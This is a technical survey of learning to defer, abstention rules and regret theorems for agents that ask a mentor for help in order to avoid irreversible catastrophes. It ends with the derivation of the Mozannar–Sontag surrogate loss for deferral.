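# Learning to defer and asking for clarification in machine learning systems

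## What it means for a system to hand over a decision or ask

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning concerned with systems that can pass a case to someone else instead of deciding it. The typical system is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a skin photograph "melanoma" or "benign", or an online comment "hateful" or "acceptable". Most classifiers return an answer for every input, even when the evidence for it is weak. Work on letting classifiers decline to answer dates back to pattern recognition research in the 1950s. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gave the name "learning to defer" to a version in which training also takes account of whoever receives the case. The same problem has since come up in agents built on language models, which book travel, edit files or run code for a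 user, and which can stop to ask what the user wants or whether they may go ahead.

Research on classifiers and agents compares the results of having the system decide immediately or turn to a person first. But researchers use overlapping terms for different acts, and a finding about one act often does not hold for another.

### Four acts

A system that abstains gives no answer, and the mathematics assigns a fixed penalty for this without modelling what happens to the case afterwards. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what the penalty might represent: ordering further medical tests, or transferring a caller from an automated telephone line to a customer representative. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for abstaining. The first is that the input is ambiguous, because the classes overlap there or because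 the model is too simple to tell them apart. The second is that the input is unlike anything in the training data.

A system that defers passes the case to a particular expert, who may be a person or another model, and the expert's decision stands. In the set-up of Madras and colleagues, the model either predicts or outputs PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks, decides alone. Deferral takes up the expert's time and leaves the system open to the expert's mistakes. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deferral from ordinary human oversight, in which an overseer receives the machine's prediction for every case and accepts or rejects it. Under deferral, a router (the part of the system that decides who handles a case) gives each case to either the machine or the expert, so the expert looks only at the cases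 the router sends.

When a system asks a clarifying question, it keeps the decision, and the user only supplies information about what they want. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams of people and agents, describes a support agent whose customer has two active orders and mentions cancelling one. The agent sends a short question with fixed options, and a default applies if nobody answers in time. Asking causes an interruption and some delay. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models how people decide whether to ask, weighing the expected regret of acting on a guess against the pressure to get on with the task.

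When an agent requests permission, it names an action and waits for a yes or no. The person decides whether the action happens, though the agent has chosen it and will carry it out. Each request takes attention, which people may run short of. Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users accept 93% of its manual permission prompts. Users may be carefully approving mostly harmless actions or clicking without thinking, but either way most of the prompts did not change what the agent did.

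*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user. In order of increasing autonomy for the agent, the roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent plans and works. An approver only says yes or no, so an agent that asks for approval ranks one level above one that asks for guidance. An agent that constantly asks for permission may therefore leave its user with less influence over the work than one that asks a few good questions early.

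Recent papers on agents use terms loosely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, count refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action all as "abstention". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, also use the word for several acts, but they match each act to what is missing. If a payroll tool needs an amount and the user has said only "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask how much and which Sarah. If the agent cannot confirm that an earlier step worked, it should run one limited check and hand the task to a person if the check fails. If the next step would create a binding commitment that nobody has approved, it should state the consequences and request approval. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking the user from looking up a fact, and it counts any confirmation required by company policy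 as acting. That seems right, because the agent already knows what the user wants, and the "yes" gives it authority to act but little new information.

### Chow's rule and the deferral rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining always has a loss of c. If the most likely class has probability p, answering with that class has an expected loss of 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss when p is below 1 − c.

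This is Chow's rule. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also derives how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the two-class case. If the penalty for abstaining is c = 0.2 and the penalty for an error is 1, the system answers "positive" when the probability of positive is above 0.8, "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The paper keeps c below 0.5, as most of the literature does. With two classes, a system with a larger c would never abstain, because the likeliest class always has a probability of at least one half.

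The deferral rule has no fixed penalty for handing over a decision. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) has the system defer when the expert's probability of being right on an input is at least as high as the probability of the most likely class. This rule follows from a loss that counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it hands over.

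The two rules can lead to different decisions on the same case. Suppose the model gives its most likely class a probability of 80%, the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, and the human who would take over is right on 70% of similar cases. Under Chow's rule the threshold is 90%, so the system abstains. Under the deferral rule the system keeps the case, because 70% is less than 80%. If the system follows Chow's rule and the case goes to the human, the chance of a mistake rises from 20% to 30%.

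The problem is the charge of 0.1. Madras and colleagues prove that abstention is the special case of deferral in which the expert has the same expected loss on every input. A charge of 0.1 thus amounts to assuming that the recipient is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, which isn't true of this human. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that performs badly on melanomas that lack pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Chow's rule gives the correct answer when the charge is accurate, for instance when a laboratory test will settle the matter at a tenth of the loss from a mistake.

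With several experts, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that the system should keep the case if its top class probability is at least the best expert's chance of being right, and otherwise send it to that expert. If experts charge for their time, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds each expert's fee to their expected loss before comparing. For an expert who is right 85% of the time and charges 0.1, the total is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25, which is worse than the expected loss of 0.2 for a model that is right 80% of the time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses the name "Chow's rule" for the comparison with the expert as well.

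### Why routing can beat both parties

Take a stream of cases made up of two equally common types, A and B, with these rates of correct decisions:

| Who decides | Type A | Type B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Human alone | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Model takes A, human takes B | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the model alone gets 225 wrong and the human alone gets 175 wrong. Perfect routing reduces the errors to 100 without any improvement in the model or the human. Routing can help even if the human is more accurate overall, as long as the model is more accurate on some cases and the router can identify them.

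Any gain from routing depends mostly on that last condition. If the router identifies the type correctly a fraction q of the time, for both types alike, overall accuracy is 70% + 20% × q. A router that is right nine times in ten gives 88%. Routing by coin flip gives 80%, which is worse than leaving everything to the human. Routing matches the human alone at q = 62.5%. This calculation also assumes that the human stays at 85% when every case that arrives is of type B, which only a trial with people can establish.

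Both rules depend on probabilities, and a model's stated probabilities may be wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions to which it assigns 80% turn out to be correct. If an overconfident model states 95% where it is right 80% of the time, it will keep cases that it should give up under Chow's rule with a penalty c of 0.1. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that these probabilities are hard to estimate with deep neural networks, but that the rule needs less than full calibration. With c = 0.2, the system must correctly determine whether the probability is above 0.8, but not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

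Calibration is not enough for good routing either. A model that assigned 77.5% confidence to every case in the table would be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because its confidence would be the same for A and B. Chow's rule can also miss inputs unlike anything in the training data, because it catches them only if the model's top probability falls, which the rule does not ensure.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. With perfect routing in the example, coverage is 50%, accuracy on the covered cases is 95%, and accuracy across the whole system is 90%. Developers can raise accuracy on the covered cases almost as much as they like by having the model keep only the easiest ones, so high accuracy at low coverage is not very informative without the expert's accuracy on the rest.

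### Regret and feedback

An agent that works for months, and learns as it goes, needs a measure that adds up over time. The standard one is regret: how much worse the agent does over a run than some reference policy. If the reference earns a payoff of $m_t$ in round $t$ and the agent earns $a_t$, regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (m_t - a_t).$$

The meaning of low regret depends on the reference. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) uses the best single action in hindsight. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a mentor, who shows the agent which action to take when it asks. Low regret against a poor mentor only means that the agent does about as poorly as the mentor.

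Theorists study how regret grows with the number of rounds. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and one agent falls short of its reference by 0.01 in every round. Its regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million. This growth is linear, and the average loss per round stays at 0.01. Now suppose a second agent's regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Its regret is also 100 after 10,000 rounds but only 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Because this growth is sublinear, the average loss approaches zero even though total regret keeps rising. For comparison, Hartline's bound for a standard algorithm that chooses actions more often the better they have paid so far is about 1,665 over a million rounds with two actions.

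Sublinear regret offers little reassurance when a single mistake is irreparable, because a total regret of 1,000 could mean 1,000 disasters. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret to shrink as the run gets longer, so that the overall chance of catastrophe falls towards the mentor's.

Hartline's figure depends on full feedback, meaning that after every round the algorithm learns what reward each action would have given. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and by evening can look up how all the others did. A news website gets less information, because it can record whether a visitor clicked on the headline it showed but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Slivkins calls this bandit feedback, and it forces an algorithm to try some actions just to learn about them. Some problems fall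 between the two. For example, a shop that makes a sale at one price can infer that the customer would also have bought at any lower price.

An agent that asks for help may have less information than any of these. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, it never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers when it asks. Once it stops asking, it learns nothing more and cannot tell from its own record that it has gone wrong. Deferral has a similar problem. Mou and colleagues point out that a deployed system can observe whether the expert was right only on the cases it deferred, and only if somebody later checks the expert's decisions. A hospital that passes half its scans to a radiologist gets no evidence of how she would have done on the other half.

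Theorems about these systems provide different kinds of guarantee. A consistency guarantee concerns training: given unlimited data, minimising a surrogate loss also minimises the true loss of the model and expert together. The surrogate is a smooth objective used in place of the error count, which is too jagged to optimise directly. A coverage guarantee concerns prediction sets, which are short lists of candidate answers. Coverage here means the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer, and the guarantee is that this share will be at least a chosen level, such as 90%. A regret guarantee concerns operation and limits how far the agent can fall behind its reference over the whole run, including the mistakes it makes while still learning.

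## What regret theorems prove about an agent that asks a mentor

An agent that runs a 0.1% risk of disaster at every step has about a 63% chance of a disaster within 1,000 steps, because its chance of avoiding one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Low average regret does not rule out such an agent. The agent with square-root regret in the earlier example also falls short by an average of 0.1% per round over a million rounds, which is a good result if the shortfall is lost revenue. But if the shortfall is the chance of an accident that ends everything, the agent's chance of finishing the run is about $e^{-1000}$.

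Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply payoffs instead of adding them. The payoff in a round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The product over all rounds is then the chance of getting through the whole run, and this holds whether or not the risks in different rounds are independent. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's:

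$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation in round $t$, $y_t$ is the agent's action, $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the action the mentor would take, and $\mu_t$ gives the payoff. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of surviving the run and the agent has a 95% chance, regret is 0.04.

This total can shrink towards zero in longer runs, even though risk only accumulates during a run, because the guarantee compares runs of different planned lengths, and an agent facing a longer run applies stricter limits from the first round. For it to do so, the agent's excess risk per round has to shrink faster than $1/T$. At exactly $1/T$, the total stays near 63% however long the run is.

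Trial and error cannot guarantee low regret when a mistake can be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments with two actions each. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, a and b are swapped. An agent that has tried neither action cannot tell which environment it is in, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Kosoy calls the bad state a trap and points out that algorithms designed for environments that reset eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try everything. An agent that gets only one attempt needs information from another source, such as a mentor.

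### What the agent knows and sees

In each round of the model, the agent observes a situation described by $n$ numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows which action they would take, and the agent receives the payoff of that action. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal.

The agent never observes payoffs, which is realistic, since it could not tell from an uneventful round whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. Because the algorithm does not use payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions.

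The main assumption is local generalization, which means that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left side is what the agent loses in situation $x$ by copying what the mentor did in $x'$. If $L$ is 2 and the situations are 0.01 apart, copying changes the chance of survival in that round by at most two percentage points.

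Whether the assumption holds depends on how numbers describe the situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the 2024 paper, gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a description that recorded size as a single number could break the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know $L$ or the description itself, but it must be able to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

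Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, the payoff could be 1 whenever the agent agrees with the mentor and 0 otherwise, so a single deviation would be fatal. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent cannot avoid all mistakes, even under the other assumptions of their positive result.

The agent also knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's. The set can be infinite, but it must not be too flexible. Learning theory has two standard measures of flexibility. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains, for each possible pattern of yes-or-no actions, a policy that produces it. For example, the policies of the form "operate if the score is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single score, one cutoff gives yes and another gives no, but for two different scores, no cutoff gives yes to the lower and no to the higher.

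The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing each new situation in response to what has happened so far. It is infinite for cutoffs, because the opponent can keep picking a score in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie. The positive theorems require either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension together with smoothness, which means that no set of situations is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a set that has a 1% probability under the reference distribution can have at most a 10% probability in any round.

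### Why a perfect mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the set of policies is unrestricted and the number of questions is sublinear in $T$, worst-case expected regret goes to 1. This is the maximum possible regret, and it means that the agent is almost certain not to survive in a case where the mentor certainly would. The result holds even if situations are drawn at random from the interval between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

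The proof divides the interval into many equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each section. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is also 1 at the edges of the section but dips slightly below 1 in the middle, by as much as local generalization allows. Because the two payoffs are equal at every edge, the safe action can switch from one section to the next, and the agent learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer in one.

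With a million rounds, 10,000 questions and $L = 1$, the proof uses about 100,000 sections, the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of rounds. The wrong action carries a risk of at most 5 in a million, and 2.5 in a million on average. The agent can ask in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of surviving all million rounds is about 32%. If the number of questions grows as $T^{2/3}$, the agent asks a million questions in a billion rounds, and its chance of survival falls to about 2%.

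The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the agent could ask a question in every one. With as many sections as rounds, the dips would be so shallow that an agent could be wrong every time and still have about a 61% chance of surviving.

The agent fails here because the mentor's policy could follow any pattern across the sections. The VC dimension of the set of possible policies therefore equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as the run gets longer. The positive theorems assume a fixed VC dimension.

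### The algorithm

The version in the follow-up by Plaut and colleagues combines a default learner, which would do well if mistakes were harmless, with a check for unfamiliar situations. In each round:

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its record of earlier unfamiliar situations for those in which the mentor chose this same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
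3. If that distance is more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or if the record contains no such case, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and adds the case to its record.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

To train the default learner, the agent also asks the mentor in some rounds chosen at random. One suitable learner keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the full set of policies, and picks each action with a probability equal to the combined weight of the policies that favour it. After each of these training answers, the learner cuts the weight of every policy that disagreed with the mentor to about 37% of its value, then rescales all the weights.

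Step 2 considers only cases with the proposed action, because only those are evidence that the proposal is safe. If the default learner proposes to operate, the step considers similar patients on whom the mentor operated and ignores those for whom the mentor chose to wait.

The regret bound follows from multiplying two quantities. Call a round a mistake if the agent's action differs from what the mentor would have done. Whenever the agent acts without asking, a recorded case within distance $\varepsilon$ has the mentor taking the same action, so by local generalization the mistake costs at most $L\varepsilon$. Over the whole run,

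$$\text{regret} \le \text{number of mistakes} \times L\varepsilon.$$

The default learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Both are needed, because even a learner that makes few mistakes could make a fatal one. If the distance check were used without a good learner, it would allow a small extra risk in nearly every round, and those risks would add up.

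In both parts, the agent has to ask questions to stay safe. Training the default learner on a fraction $p$ of the rounds multiplies its mistakes by about $1/p$ compared with a learner that sees every answer. The distance check needs enough recorded cases to cover the space of situations. On a line one unit long, about 1,000 cases put every point within 0.001 of a recorded case. In ten dimensions, even a spacing of 0.1 takes about ten billion cases.

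For one dimension and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the parameters chosen by Plaut and colleagues give a threshold of 0.001. The agent asks about 31,600 training questions and makes about 32 mistakes. When $L = 1$, each mistake lowers its chance of survival by at most 0.001, so that chance is at most about 3 percentage points below the mentor's.

### Irreversible moves

In the model so far, the agent's actions do not determine what situations it faces later, and its only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent in a Markov decision process could earn nearly as much as the mentor while asking less and less often. In this standard model, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Some moves may be irreversible, and the agent gets a single run with no resets.

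Plaut and colleagues answer yes in the follow-up, under the same assumptions about policies and similarity. They define regret by comparing the mentor and the agent, each run separately from the same starting state. This is stricter than a common alternative, which measures only how close the agent comes to the best it can do from whatever state it has reached. By that measure, an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as a success, because nothing it does there makes a difference.

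The proof consists of three reductions, each converting an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts from a learner that sees the right answer after every round. The first reduction trains this learner only on randomly chosen rounds, which gives the factor of $1/p$ above. The idea goes back to work on label-efficient prediction, in which a forecaster sees the correct answer only on request. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* that a forecaster can bring its average regret to zero with a number of requests that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so very few questions are enough when mistakes do little harm.

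The 2024 paper also trained its learner on randomly chosen rounds, but it relied on a result from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), under which mistakes grow as $1/p^2$. The follow-up reduces this to $1/p$ by using the fact that the policy set includes the mentor's own policy, which predicts the mentor perfectly.

The second reduction adds the distance check so that the learner also avoids catastrophe. In the third, Plaut and colleagues keep the same algorithm and prove that it also earns high reward. Local generalization now applies to moves between states, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. An agent that deviates rarely and slightly is therefore unlikely to reach a state the mentor would not have reached. Regret in the decision process is at most $T + 1$ times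 the regret for avoiding catastrophe. Since the regret for avoiding catastrophe shrinks towards zero, the product grows more slowly than $T$.

In the example with one dimension and a million rounds, this gives a regret of about 32,000, or an average of 3% per round. An agent could have this regret if it had a 97% chance of matching the mentor and a 3% chance of falling into a trap at the start. The theorem makes such an early disaster less likely as the planned run gets longer, but does not rule it out in any particular run.

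### How often the agent has to ask

The number of questions in the follow-up grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, apart from constants and logarithms. Dividing by $T$ gives a query rate of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. It does go to zero, but the number of dimensions decides how fast:

| Dimensions $n$ | Query rate at a million rounds | Query rate at a billion rounds | Rounds needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
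| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | $10^{404}$ |

An agent making a billion decisions per second since the universe began would have made fewer than $10^{27}$ by now. So in ten or more dimensions, the guarantee that the agent will become self-sufficient has no practical use. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large.

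The safety guarantee also weakens, because the bound on how far the agent's chance of catastrophe can exceed the mentor's is also about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the theorem allows the agent to ask in about 53% of rounds and still have a chance of catastrophe about 53 percentage points above the mentor's.

A designer can lower the query rate by training the default learner less often and accepting more mistakes, but only up to a point. With $L = 1$, the regret bound stays below 1 only if the fraction of training rounds is larger than the threshold $\varepsilon$, and a larger $\varepsilon$ means fewer questions from the distance check. Balancing the two gives a lowest useful query rate of about $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which is 28% for ten dimensions and a million rounds. At that setting, the regret bound no longer shrinks. The 2024 algorithm asks more than either version,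 at a rate of $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, or 72% in the same case.

All of these are upper bounds. They show how many questions are enough for one algorithm in the worst case, but Plaut and colleagues do not prove that every safe agent must ask that many. They suggest that giving the agent recorded cases before it starts could improve the bounds a lot, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with questions. The heavy dependence on dimension may have little to do with catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent for regret in 2012, in decision processes with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable.

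Researchers proved lower bounds in 2026 for a related problem, in which an adversary adds inputs to an ordinary stream and the learner may abstain. Under the rules in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026), mistakes always count against the learner, abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, and the learner never finds out which inputs the adversary added. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) constructs a case with a VC dimension of only 1 in which almost every new input forces the learner either to abstain or to accept at least a 1-in-$\sqrt{T}$ chance of a mistake. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives a learner whose errors grow as about $d^2 T^{3/4}$ for any set of VC dimension $d$, provided the adversary does not react to what the learner does. The exponent of $T$ does not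 depend on geometric dimension. But this problem has no mentor and no irreparable errors, so these results do not establish how rarely an agent of the kind Plaut and colleagues study could ask for help.

### Guarantees under other assumptions

Unlike the distance check, which allows mistakes but limits their harm, an older approach forbids them. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that must be accurate whenever it answers, except for a small chance that the whole run fails, but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times and then see the answer. If the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and the answers contain no noise, it can answer whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree and otherwise say "I don't know". Each answer it then sees eliminates at least one hypothesis. In one of the paper's examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron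 starts a fight whenever present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 380 times, compared with about a million if he had to see every possible group of patrons once.

A learner that is forbidden to make mistakes, though, can have to say "I don't know" very often. For rules that require several conditions to hold together, drawn from $n$ possible yes-or-no conditions, a learner that may guess can learn the rule with at most $n + 1$ mistakes. One that may not guess can have to say "I don't know" on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 possible conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million "I don't know" answers. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, analysed the range between these extremes.

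Kosoy applied a similar method of elimination to decision processes with traps. The agent takes an action without asking only if the mentor would have some chance of taking it under every hypothesis the agent still considers. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action. Under these conditions, the agent can outperform its mentor. If no action is dangerous, even a mentor who picks actions at random is sufficient.

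In Kosoy's result, regret over an effective horizon of $T$ rounds grows as $T^{3/4}$. The number of questions grows as $T^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million rounds. This looks far better than the figures in the table, but it depends on the agent starting with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. In the worst-case version of the result, the bound on questions also grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so with 1,000 hypotheses it allows a question in every one of the million rounds.

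*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the learner request trial runs of a policy it specifies. The paper reports regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with order $\log T$ trial steps, for a large class of decision processes with irreversible moves. Plaut and colleagues object that both bounds depend on a measure of how bad an irreversible action can be, and so become linear in the worst case. Both this result and Kosoy's require a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every state. An agent that never sees exactly the same situation twice has to rely on some notion of similarity instead, which introduces the dependence on dimension.

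*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes much less about the environment. Its agent starts with a countable list of possible world-models, which must include the true one, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, say 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and works out how well the mentor would do in that case. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

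In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point on, and the probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers could not have described that event. But the results on performance and asking hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes, and the agent's beliefs are intractable to compute in general. Plaut and colleagues chose local generalization partly to avoid this intractability, since it requires only distances.

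A mentor may also be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every deployed system, but knowledge of the environment can take the mentor's place. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents methods for learning the best policy in a finite process with irreversible moves, such as a robot descending a slope it may not be able to climb again. The learner needs no mentor, but it must know in advance which states each action can lead to.

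*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) instead gives the agent a safe option, which is to do nothing and receive a reward of zero. Otherwise, the agent follows an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes gradually with distance from them. The agent tries the policy only inside a trusted region, and stops using it wherever the evidence shows that it does harm. If situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

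Liaw and Plaut also prove that both caution and some familiar situations are necessary. If the distribution of situations has a heavy enough tail, an algorithm that always tries the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret. And if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. An agent that does nothing doesn't learn what the policy would have earned, so it can find out whether it was too cautious only by trying the policy.

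## How a classifier learns to pass cases to a human expert

A classifier that defers usually learns from past cases before it acts, whereas the agents in the regret theorems learn while they act, so their mistakes count from the first round. Each record of a past case holds the input, the correct answer and an expert's answer. Training must produce both a classifier and a router from these records, and the best choice of each depends on the other.

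Madras and colleagues started from the older objective for abstention, which adds the model's losses on the cases it keeps to a constant penalty for each case it passes on. They replaced the constant with the expert's own loss on that case. Passing on a case then adds little to the objective if the expert gets it right, but as much as any other mistake if the expert gets it wrong. Training therefore favours routers that avoid passing on cases the expert is likely to get wrong.

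In one experiment, Madras and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of about 11,000 criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. A second neural network stood in for the human expert. It was also given whether each defendant had gone on to commit a violent crime, and it was wrong in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for a model without that information. To imitate an inconsistent human, they then flipped 30% of the expert's answers about defendants younger than average, which made it less accurate overall than the model. If the expert had been equally accurate at all ages before this change, its error rate for the younger group would have risen to about 40%.

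The router learned to pass on more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. System accuracy rose until the router was passing on about 40% of cases, and the best combinations of model and expert outperformed either one alone. With a constant penalty for passing, the first 10% of passes helped barely more than the last 10%. But the expert's accuracy in this test depended on age, which was one of the model's inputs. A real person's errors may depend on things that aren't in the inputs, such as fatigue.

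### Why the system loss is hard to minimise

Write $h(x)$ for the classifier's answer, $m$ for the expert's answer and $y$ for the correct one, and let $r(x) = 1$ mean that the router defers. The deferral loss is

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 0] + \mathbf{1}[m \neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 1]\big].$$

Each bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the loss is the error rate of the classifier and expert as one system.

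To train a neural network, a program calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. This does not work when the loss is the error rate, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. If the router defers when its score exceeds 0.5, raising the score from 0.40 to 0.41 changes nothing. The error rate can change only when the score crosses 0.5 and the case switches between the classifier and the expert.

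Madras and colleagues smoothed the loss by having the router output a probability of deferring, then using that probability to average the classifier's and the expert's losses. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended this approach to more than two classes and proved that minimising the resulting loss may not give the best rule, even with unlimited data. When they trained a system this way on photographs, it learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so keeping every case eventually gave a lower training loss than deferring.

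A simpler approach is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. With unlimited data, this leads to the best rule. With limited data or a simple model, though, training goes partly toward improving the classifier on cases that the expert will handle anyway.

### Deferral as one more class

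Mozannar and Sontag's own solution treats "defer" as an extra class. An ordinary classifier computes a score $g_i$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}.$$

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is small when the correct class $y$ has a high probability. The new system adds a score, $g_\perp$, for deferring.

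To find the right loss for this larger set of options, Mozannar and Sontag give each option a cost on each recorded case. The correct class costs 0 and every wrong class costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the expert was right and 1 if the expert was wrong. They then weight each option by how much cheaper it is than the most expensive one. The correct class has a weight of 1, "defer" has a weight of 1 if the expert was right, and everything else has a weight of 0. Cross-entropy with these weights gives the surrogate loss:

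$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

If the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the system trains on the case like an ordinary classifier.

Now take all cases with the same input $x$. Let $\eta_i$ be the probability that class $i$ is correct, and let $a$ be the probability that the expert is right. The average loss over these cases is

$$-\sum_i \eta_i \log p_i - a \log p_\perp.$$

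Because the shares must sum to 1, increasing one means reducing another. At the minimum, a small increase must be worth the same for every option, so the ratio of weight to share is equal for all of them. The weights sum to $1 + a$, which gives

$$p_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1 + a}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{a}{1 + a}.$$

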